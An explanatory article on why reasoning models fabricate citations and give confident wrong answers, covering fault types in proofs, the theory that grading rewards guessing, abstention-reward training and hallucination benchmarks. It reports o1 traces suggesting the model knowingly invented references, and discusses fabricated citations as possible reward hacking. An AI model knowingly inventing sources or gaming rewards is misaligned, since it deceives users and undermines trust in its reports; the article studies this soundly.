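# Hallucinated citations and confident wrong answers in reasoning models

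## What it means for a model to cite a result instead of deriving it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. For a mathematical problem, this working, called the reasoning trace, contains attempts, checks and abandoned ideas, and can run to many pages. The model then writes a solution, which is the proof or explanation meant for the reader. The solution usually contains a final answer, such as a number, a formula, or a yes or no. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the standard examples, and treats a reasoning model as a function with two outputs, the thoughts and the answer. For proofs, we also need to separate the solution from its final answer, because a reader can accept the answer and reject the argument for it.

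A model's argument may be a derivation, in which each step follows from the givens, earlier steps or correctly stated known results. The model may also appeal to authority at some point by naming a source or theorem, or calling a claim "standard", instead of deriving the result. Many such appeals are fine, but in others the model cites a paper that does not exist or applies a real theorem to a problem it does not cover, partly because training can reward a confident guess over an admission of doubt.

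### What an outsider can see

Most users see the solution and the answer but never the trace. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but newer Claude models omit the summary by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar optional summary for GPT-5.5, along with a count of the hidden tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Google also offers only summaries, according to its *Gemini thinking*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek returns the trace in a field beside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode*. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also return the trace, although OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show the raw text to end users.

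A summary of a model's reasoning trace is weak evidence of what the trace contains, because the summarising model may have added a non-existent lemma or dropped one that was there. People outside the company that makes a commercial model therefore check its citations using the written solution.

### Hallucination and confident wrong answers

Wang and colleagues define hallucination as output that looks coherent and plausible but conflicts with the input, the context or the facts. This definition covers invented references, but it fits proofs less well because statements in a proof need support as well as truth. A true statement without support is not a hallucination under this definition, yet it leaves the proof incomplete. It is clearest to keep "hallucination" for false content (a source that does not exist, a wrong account of what a source contains, a false claim stated as fact) and to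 treat missing support as a separate fault, whether or not the statement is true.

A confident wrong answer is one the model gives without stating any doubt, when it could have abstained. Abstaining can mean refusing to answer or, more usefully, saying that a solution is partial. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 245 university-level proof problems, instructs the model to say when it is unsure of a step or cannot prove an intermediate result.

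### A sequence and a sound proof

If you enter any real number into a calculator set to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, the display settles at about 0.739. Starting from 1, the values are 0.540, 0.858, 0.654, 0.793, 0.701, and so on, approaching the limit from both sides. The task is to prove that the sequence defined by x(n+1) = cos x(n) converges from every real starting value and to find its limit.

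A sound solution can cite Banach's fixed-point theorem, which dates from 1922. For a function f on a closed interval, the theorem has two conditions: f must send the interval into itself, and there must be a single constant q below 1 such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ q |x − y|

for all x and y in the interval. Then f has exactly one fixed point there, a value with f(x) = x, and repeated application of f converges to it from any start in the interval. It remains to check the cosine against these conditions on [0, 1].

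1. On [0, 1] the cosine falls from 1 to cos 1, about 0.540, so it sends the interval into itself.
2. Its slope is −sin x, whose size on the interval is at most sin 1, about 0.841. By the mean value theorem that number serves as q.
3. Whatever the start, x(1) lies between −1 and 1. The cosine of such a number lies between 0.540 and 1, so x(2) and every later term lie in [0, 1].

The sequence therefore converges, and its limit is the one solution of x = cos x, about 0.739.

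### When an appeal to a known result is legitimate

This solution cites Banach's theorem without proving it. Nearly all human mathematics cites earlier results in this way, because a paper that rederived everything it used would never reach its subject. The citation is legitimate because the theorem exists, it states the result the solution uses, and the solution checks the theorem's conditions.

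The cited result must also be one that the reader will accept without proof, which depends on the setting. The instructions of Kong and colleagues allow a theorem if it has a name and is famous enough for something like a Wikipedia page. The whole proof gets a zero if it cites a result from a research paper that would not appear in school or an early university course. That rule is sensible for an examination but would exclude most research mathematics. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) set different terms in *QED*. QED is a harness, meaning code that calls models repeatedly to draft, criticise and revise a proof, and is built for open research problems. It may cite papers, but each citation must give the exact statement, title, authors and location, and must show that every condition holds in the case at hand. When they switched off the separate citation check as an experiment, one attempt rested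 a key step on a theorem that may well be true but appears only in unpublished research notes, which a reader has no way to look up.

In any setting, a solution cannot cite the result it was asked to prove. For example, it is well known that repeated cosines converge to a limit called the Dottie number. A paper on another subject could mention this in passing, but mentioning it would not be a valid answer if the task were to prove the convergence.

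### Five faults behind one right answer

Each of the following versions ends at 0.739, so a grader who compares final answers would give all of them full marks.

Suppose the solution applies Banach's theorem to the cosine on the whole real line. The slope of the cosine reaches size 1 at points such as π/2, so no constant q below 1 works. This is a misapplied theorem, a real result used where its conditions do not hold. The cosine still brings any two different points strictly closer together, but that does not guarantee convergence. The function √(x² + 1) does the same, yet starting from 0 it produces 1, √2, √3 and so on without limit. A short repair is to restrict the argument to [0, 1], or to apply the theorem to two steps at once, which works because the slope of cos(cos x) never exceeds 0.841 in size.

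Kong and colleagues also include theorems whose conditions the model never verified in this category. They would count "Banach's theorem on [0, 1] gives convergence" as a misapplication if the model doesn't mention the slope. Under the narrower definition, it is a correct proof with a gap that a reader can fill in a minute. Two studies could therefore report different numbers of misapplications only because they define the term differently.

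In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) audited eight proofs that Google's mid-tier model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three questions from working mathematicians. One proof used a genuine integral formula of Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika as if an extra "twist" in the integrand made no difference. The formula holds without the twist, but the question was about the twist's effect.

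Now suppose the solution reads: "By the Varga–Osterholm theorem, if f is smooth and bounded, then repeated application of f converges from every start." The theorem and its name are invented for this example. A fabricated citation is a reference to a paper, theorem or legal case that does not exist. The statement here is also false. The function 2 cos x is smooth and bounded, but applying it repeatedly from a start of 1 gives 1.08, 0.94, 1.18, 0.77, 1.44, 0.26, moving away from its only fixed point, near 1.03. A model can also invent a reference for a true statement.

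An unsupported citation is harder to catch than a fabricated one because the source is real, so checking that it exists won't reveal the error. Suppose a solution cites a theorem in a real textbook as proof that an iteration converges, but the cited theorem is Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. In one dimension, that theorem guarantees that every continuous function from a closed interval into itself has a fixed point, but not that applying the function repeatedly will lead to it. For example, the function 1 − x on [0, 1] has the fixed point 0.5, but starting from 0.2, the iteration alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

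A model asked for the limit of a sequence made by applying cos x repeatedly might write, "It is standard that this converges. The limit L then satisfies L = cos L, so L is about 0.739." The algebra in the second sentence is correct, but the first sentence is an essential, non-obvious premise with neither proof nor source. With 2 cos x in place of cos x, the same argument gives a limit of about 1.03 for a sequence that has none, which is a confident wrong answer. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this fault "premise smuggling". In one of their examples, the question was whether a probability measure from quantum field theory in three dimensions is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that both assign probability zero to the same events. The model declared the measure equivalent to a simpler, Gaussian one and added, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." That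 claim is false in three dimensions, and it was the point the question tested. The rest of the proof followed correctly from the false claim and reached the wrong answer.

The same gap can occur without any tell-tale phrase. One problem in *AdvancedMathBench* asks for a proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. A model showed that any minimiser would have to be a circle and declared the proof complete, without showing that a minimiser exists. The conclusion is true, but the expert reviewer marked the step as a fatal error. It is the same kind of error as solving L = cos L for a limit before showing that the limit exists. An and colleagues noticed that the models they tested tended to write "clearly" at the hard steps and give detail on the routine ones.

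The last fault is attribution failure, the use of earlier work without credit, which does not affect whether the mathematics is correct. The earlier sound solution would have this fault if it presented the contraction argument as new and did not mention Banach. This hardly matters in a homework answer, but it matters a good deal when a developer announces that a model has solved an open problem. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and An and colleagues note that critics have called some AI solutions to them rediscoveries of published results. It is hard to tell from outside whether a model used the earlier proof or found the argument independently.

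QED's citation check helps separate these faults because it tests for one thing at a time. If the source's address doesn't work, or the title and authors don't match, that suggests the citation is fabricated or at least garbled. If the statement doesn't appear at the stated place in the stated words, the citation is unsupported. If the theorem's conditions don't hold in this proof, the theorem is misapplied. The check misses unsupported premises because they have no citation to test, and finding an attribution failure requires searching the literature for a source that the solution never mentions.

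### Choosing a denominator

Suppose a model writes ten proofs containing 30 citations, and three of the citations are bad. Then 10% of the citations are bad, but the share of proofs with a bad citation is 10% if all three are in one proof and 30% if they are in three different proofs. The rate per citation is useful to a librarian checking references, while someone deciding whether to rely on a proof needs the rate per proof, because one bad citation at an essential step can invalidate the argument.

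Banerjee and Bhattacharjee audited eight proofs containing 22 citations. Software matched 16 of the citations to papers and left six for a human to check, and the audit confirmed no fabrication among the 22. Yet every proof contained at least one smuggled premise, if the term is read broadly to include misapplied theorems. The sample was small, and only one person judged it. Smuggled premises are also hard to express as a share of claims, because one would first have to count every claim that needed support.

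Some studies report each type of error as a share of failed proofs rather than of all proofs, which can reverse a comparison between models. Kong and colleagues used the category "assumption errors" for unjustified assumptions and misapplied theorems. These made up 12 of the 94 failures (12.8%) of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, and 17 of the 177 failures (9.6%) of the much weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B. GPT-5.5 has the higher share, but it failed far less often. If the analysis took one proof for each of the 245 problems, as GPT-5.5's failure count suggests, assumption errors occurred in about 5% of all GPT-5.5's proofs and 7% of Intern-S2-Preview-35B's.

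An and colleagues write that, without a citation check, "a high percentage" of the citations from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in research-level proofs had something wrong with them, but they give no figure. The faults they list range from fabricated theorems to dead web addresses, so even an exact percentage would not show how many of the sources existed.

### Right, derived, and produced by the work

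For any solution, we can ask whether the answer is right, whether it follows from the written work, and whether the written work produced it. In the cosine example, the first question has the same answer for every version, but only the sound version and the uncredited one pass the second.

The third question is what happened inside the model. Since 0.739 is a famous constant, a model might recall it, or estimate it from a few numerical steps, and then compose the Banach argument around it. The proof would be no less valid, just as a mathematician can find a limit on a calculator and prove it afterwards. But the argument would be a poor record of where the number came from. Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what determined the answer. A trace can be faithful even when the reasoning is bad, as it would be if a model reached 0.739 by misapplying Banach's theorem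 to the whole real line and the trace showed that step.

Published measures do not always make this distinction. Wang and colleagues describe a manual scheme that calls a response faithful when both the answer and the process are correct, unfaithful when only the answer is correct, and false when the answer is wrong. Because the scheme measures validity, a recalled 0.739 with a sound proof attached would count as faithful, while the whole-line argument would count as unfaithful even if it was exactly how the model reached its answer.

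A careful reader can check whether an answer follows from a written solution, but can't tell from the text alone where the answer came from. Researchers test this by cutting the reasoning trace short or inserting an error, then seeing whether the answer changes. This requires an editable trace, which researchers can get from open-weight models such as gpt-oss but not from Claude, GPT-5.5 or Gemini, whose traces are hidden.

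## Why training can reward invented sources and confident guesses

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model to follow instructions and, for reasoning models, to work through problems. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucination to both stages in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They prove that pretraining leads to some false statements even when every training document is true. They also argue that models keep guessing after post-training because the usual tests give no credit for "I don't know".

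### From judging statements to producing them

The proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Divide the plausible statements on a subject into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Now set a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are random picks from E. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count its verdict as "valid" if the probability is above 1/|E|, and as "error" otherwise. When the model writes freely, its rate of false statements then obeys

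error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misjudgement rate is the share of test items that get the wrong verdict. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when a question has many wrong answers and few right ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The factor of 2 arises because a false statement that passes as valid has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output but only half of 1/|E| in the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in generating statements as to its error rate in classifying them. For true statements that the model rejects, the argument relies on calibration. A calibrated model assigns about as much total probability to statements below the threshold as the training text does. The true statements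 among them can have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to false ones.

Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in training and the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 falls just below it. The model therefore classifies the true date as false along with the others and gets half the test wrong. With δ at 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364 and the actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors here, but only because it is as badly calibrated as possible, with δ at 1.

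Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it optimizes for fit to the training text. If a model put too much total probability on responses above the threshold, scaling that probability down would improve the fit. Post-training optimizes for other objectives. Kalai and colleagues reprint GPT-4 calibration plots in which a well-calibrated base model becomes less calibrated after reinforcement learning. The bound is therefore a theorem about base models, and we can infer little from it about a finished reasoning model.

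The bound uses no property of transformers, the network design behind most current language models, so another design that fitted the same text equally well would face it too. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, instead blame the transformer, because it must always produce a fluent continuation. Hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, as OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes. But *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system that always abstains never hallucinates, and that the hard part is to avoid false answers while still guaranteeing answers to a large range of questions.

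### Facts that appear only once

It is hard to measure the misjudgement rate of a real model directly. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues replace it with something countable, the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, many facts seen once suggest many facts never seen. With N training examples, the theorem states that, with probability at least 99%,

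error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The authors' rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms matter more than this suggests. With δ at 0, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, and a hundred million about 18%. The theorem also assumes that the facts are random, that they are independent of each other, and that there is only one way to write each of them.

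The singleton theorem fits bibliographic references less well than one might expect. A reference looks like the kind of fact the theorem covers, since nothing in a mathematical result determines the year or page of its publication. But in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an expanded version of the work in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that publications are mentioned repeatedly on home pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Few should be singletons, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. That is a conjecture about how models represent information, and the singleton theorem does not establish it.

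Repetition seems to help, but a model may need to see a detail far more than twice. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often its details appear in training data. Accuracy had an inflection point at around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word. Titles and first authors needed the least repetition, venues and numbers needed much more, and publication years remained "essentially unlearned". In a mathematical proof, a model may therefore cite a real specialist book but invent the lemma, because the lemma's number probably appears in far fewer places than the book's title.

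### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t, so t is the confidence above which answering raises the average score. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

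With t = 0, a wrong answer loses no points, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even randomly guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Most tests grade models this way. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. A search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search fails.

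The formula is a theorem about the best strategy for a test-taker. The further claim that such tests make real models guess rests on the assumption that developers choose data, methods and models by their benchmark scores. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical".

The *Nature* version added an experiment with 4,326 short factual questions and four commercial models. The prompt stated the scoring rule in one condition but not in another. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table gives average scores when a wrong answer loses 1 point.

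| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the scoring rule helped every model, so some of the guessing happened because the models hadn't been told how they would be scored. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard even when the prompt stated the rule, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, with the rule unstated, the safeguard lowered every model's score (Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61), which gives a developer who watches only accuracy a reason to leave it out. The experiment did not retrain any model, so it can't show that accuracy scores caused the overconfidence.

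### Rewarding only the final answer

Reasoning models are also trained directly on grades, through reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Wang and colleagues describe the usual "verifiable reward" as a simple fixed function that scores only the outcome, normally as right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 made this approach popular.

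Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the cosine problem and six of them reach the right answer, 0.739. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.75. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, here 0.433. Each right solution gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training makes the whole text of the right solutions more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If one of the six cites the invented Varga–Osterholm theorem, that sentence gets the same +0.58 as a careful estimate of the cosine's slope. A solution that recalls 0.739 and builds an argument around it also gets +0.58. An honest "I cannot prove that this converges", with no answer, gets −1.73. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that reason about sound, describes the same problem with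 such rewards, under which careful analysis "earns exactly what a lucky guess earns".

This follows from the definition of the reward, but it does not show that training increases false citations. A false claim in the working often leads to a wrong answer, which the reward penalises. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. The paper's explanation is that such problems have too many possible answers for bad reasoning to reach the right one by luck. When the task was to pick the better of two responses, models often picked correctly but gave a flawed reason.

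So the risk that an unsupported premise loses reward depends on the problem. On a yes-or-no question, like the one about a probability measure that Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong using a "fundamental result", a false premise has an even chance of leading to the right answer. A true but unsupported premise leads to the right answer every time. In the cosine problem, this reward doesn't penalize the unsupported claim "It is standard that this converges".

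### Rewarding steps and whole proofs

One alternative is to score each step and add up the scores. In principle, this "process reward" can mark down an invented theorem even when the answer is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes step rewards as more informative than answer rewards but harder to collect, and easier to exploit if badly specified. When a second model assigns the scores, it may favour good prose. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies high step scores for fluent but wrong solutions as a central failure of the approach. It proposes using step scores only for relative comparisons, with the final answer taking priority. That helps with fluent wrong solutions, but a scorer that never looks up references will still accept a false reference if it is well phrased.

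When the task is to prove a statement, there is no final answer to compare, so the natural choice is to reward the whole proof. How well this works depends on the checker. A proof assistant rejects any reference to a theorem missing from its library, so a proof that cites an invented lemma earns no reward. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for the complete proof with one for each command in it, and treats everything after the first faulty command as invalid.

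*VeriLogic* (2026) applies a similar idea to logic puzzles in ordinary language. The model gives a verdict and submits a formal proof, and a correct verdict earns no credit for verification if the proof is missing or rejected. This distinguishes verdicts that are supported from those that are only correct, which the answer-only reward cannot do. But the checks cover the verdict and proof, not every sentence of the reasoning, so a false citation in the prose could still go undetected.

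### Paying a model to abstain

If scoring rules encourage guessing, a developer could train with a better rule. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two rewards. Abstention quickly fell almost to zero under a right-or-wrong reward, but the model kept abstaining on a meaningful share of questions under a three-way reward that gave 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This directly supports the claim that grading affects guessing, at least when the grade is the training reward.

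Later experiments found that the effects of rewarding abstention are hard to control. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. At a reward of 0.3, the small model Qwen-3-4B-Instruct abstained on 41% of questions and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, though its accuracy also fell. The same reward made Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a smaller model, abstain on every question. The method failed on open-ended questions because the model almost never abstained before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce.

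*KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed three-way reward can push a model into an "abstention trap" early in training. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen under the formula derived above. Suppose the model's average chance of being right is below t, so that answering everything loses points. Training then makes the model less likely to answer, and because its decisions on different questions share parameters, it also stops answering questions it could get right. Once it rarely answers, it rarely earns a reward that would pull it back. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens at the same rate. The average reward still climbs from negative towards zero, so the training curve seems to show improvement. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters in one test had stopped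 answering questions it could still solve.

GRPO also distorts the penalty for wrong answers, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of attempts. Suppose the model abstains on seven of eight attempts and gets the eighth wrong. The wrong answer scores −2.65 whether the penalty was 3 or 9, and a right answer would have scored +2.65. Gains and losses therefore balance at a 50% chance of being right, whatever threshold the developer intended.

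The condition about average accuracy may explain why *TruthRL* and *KARL* report different results for similar rewards, since a model that gets most of its training questions right would not be pushed towards abstaining. The theorem covers simplified models and not a standard transformer, so the evidence for real systems comes from the experiments. These findings show that the best scoring rule for a rational test-taker can be a bad training signal, but they do not count against Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state penalties in benchmarks.

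Researchers have tried two kinds of fix. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets a separate abstention reward for each question, using an earlier version of the model to estimate its chance of success, and adjusts that reward to stop the model from refusing too often. Che and colleagues make the model answer every question and report a confidence c. They reward correct answers and also score the reported confidence as 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets the best expected score by reporting 0.7. The developer applies a confidence threshold only after training, withholding answers that fall below it. In Che and colleagues' tests, this method improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

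### Do rewards explain fabricated citations?

These abstention experiments counted wrong answers to questions, not false citations. The closest test for citations comes from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026). Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself, as a model would if it added references that only look like evidence. Naboulsi registered his predictions, then put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open-weight models, taken from before and after each stage of post-training.

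When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% in post-trained models. When the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, the share was about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. Asking for citations lowered the share in the three original base models, but base models seldom cited anything, and in a fourth base model added later, the share rose.

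Compared with base models, the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and about 17 times as high after preference training. They stayed at that level after the final stage, which was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in two of the three model families. Most of the increase therefore came before any reward based only on the final answer, and imitating answers that contain references could account for much of it. The order and mix of stages also matter for factual accuracy. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found gains when developers used both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and mostly losses when they used only one.

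Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on questions about obscure but real sources, and it did not. His verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because models that were simply obeying a request for citations would produce the same pattern. The models he tested were also smaller and older than current reasoning models. Training copies of one model under different rewards and counting the false citations from each would settle the question, but Naboulsi did not do this.

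## Tests that ask models for facts and references from memory

The most direct way to measure how often a model invents things is to turn off its search tools, ask for a fact with one correct answer, and mark the reply as correct, wrong or abstained. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024), which Kalai and colleagues used in their experiment, does this with 4,326 questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Other tests, also without search, ask for a list of papers, and the researchers then look each one up. The results are a poor guide to products that can search, but they are relevant when a model names a lemma in a proof without looking it up.

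### OpenAI's early reports

OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024), the safety report published with the model, has one of the few findings about invented references that draw on hidden reasoning traces. OpenAI had another model check o1's traces for signs of deception, and that model flagged well under 1% of responses. In some of the flagged responses, the trace suggested that o1 was aware it was making something up. This happened mainly when a user asked for references to articles, websites or books that o1 could not check without a web search, and o1 supplied plausible ones instead. If those traces faithfully reflect o1's reasoning, some fabricated citations are not simple errors of memory.

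OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) reported results on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about public facts on people.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 was more accurate than o1 but also hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, o1 left 37 questions in 100 without a right or wrong answer, and o3 left only 8. Per 100 questions, o3 had a net 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o1 would score 31 and o3 would score 26.

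That explanation does not cover o4-mini, which answered fewer questions correctly than o1 and three times as many incorrectly. It is a smaller model, and OpenAI attributed part of the result to its more limited world knowledge.

### What a hallucination rate divides by

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built a larger test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), that explicitly penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. One asks which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on "super.prop". The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the answers. If the correct value is 24.8, for example, it marks "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as wrong.

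With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstained, the two main measures are

index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The index is the scoring rule from the last section with a penalty of one point. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which makes it easy to misread. For example, if a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20, its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%. If a second model gets 70 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 10, its rate is 20/30, or 67%. The second model is better because it gives more right answers and no more wrong ones, yet it has the higher hallucination rate.

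Accuracy and the hallucination rate can rise together for two reasons. A model may guess more, as o3 seems to have done, or it may correctly answer questions it used to decline while making as many errors as before. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not get right distinguishes the two cases, because it gives wrong answers as a share of all questions.

When the test came out, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39% each. Their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, which means about 49 and 39 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the best index, 4.8, because it gave about 31 wrong answers per 100. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is what a program would score by answering "I don't know" to every question.

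### Figures for 2026 models

Scores have risen a lot since then. In a September comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6% compared with 63.6%. That nine-point difference amounts to only 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions (23.8 instead of 22.0). Correct answers rose by the same amount, so the index did not change.

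Hallucination rate and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose four points. On balance, therefore, the lower hallucination rate did not come from abstaining on questions that the older model would have got right.

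In October, Artificial Analysis replaced its AA-Omniscience test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The gap between those two figures implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of about 57%. Some of the answers may not be Fable's own, since Anthropic's service passes questions that trigger its safety filters to another Claude model.

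Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The questions have changed since then, but hardly enough to explain such a large drop. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8% and, judging by its name, has only 1.7 billion parameters. A low rate is no evidence of knowledge, because a model that can answer few questions correctly can still achieve it by declining to answer the others.

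Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream rankings to give credit for abstaining, and one now does. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the firm's general index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. For a model with results as strong as Fable 5.2's, changing one abstention to a correct answer would slightly lower the combined score from these two parts, because it would shrink the hallucination rate's denominator and so raise the rate.

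### The same starting model after different training

Comparing successive commercial models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because developers change much else between releases. Yao and colleagues tried to isolate that effect better by comparing 12 open reasoning models with the models they came from, or the nearest available relative. They tested the models on SimpleQA and on 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, an older and easier set, without the passages that normally accompany it. The table gives both models' accuracy for half of the pairs.

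| Reasoning model | Compared with | Training for reasoning | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, reasoning off | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | Reinforcement learning only | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
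| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning only | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | LLaMA-3.3-70B | Fine-tuning only | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

The four models trained both by imitating a stronger model's reasoning and by reinforcement learning all improved on both test sets. The three trained by reinforcement learning alone got worse, except that one gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA. The five trained by imitation alone all had lower average scores, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

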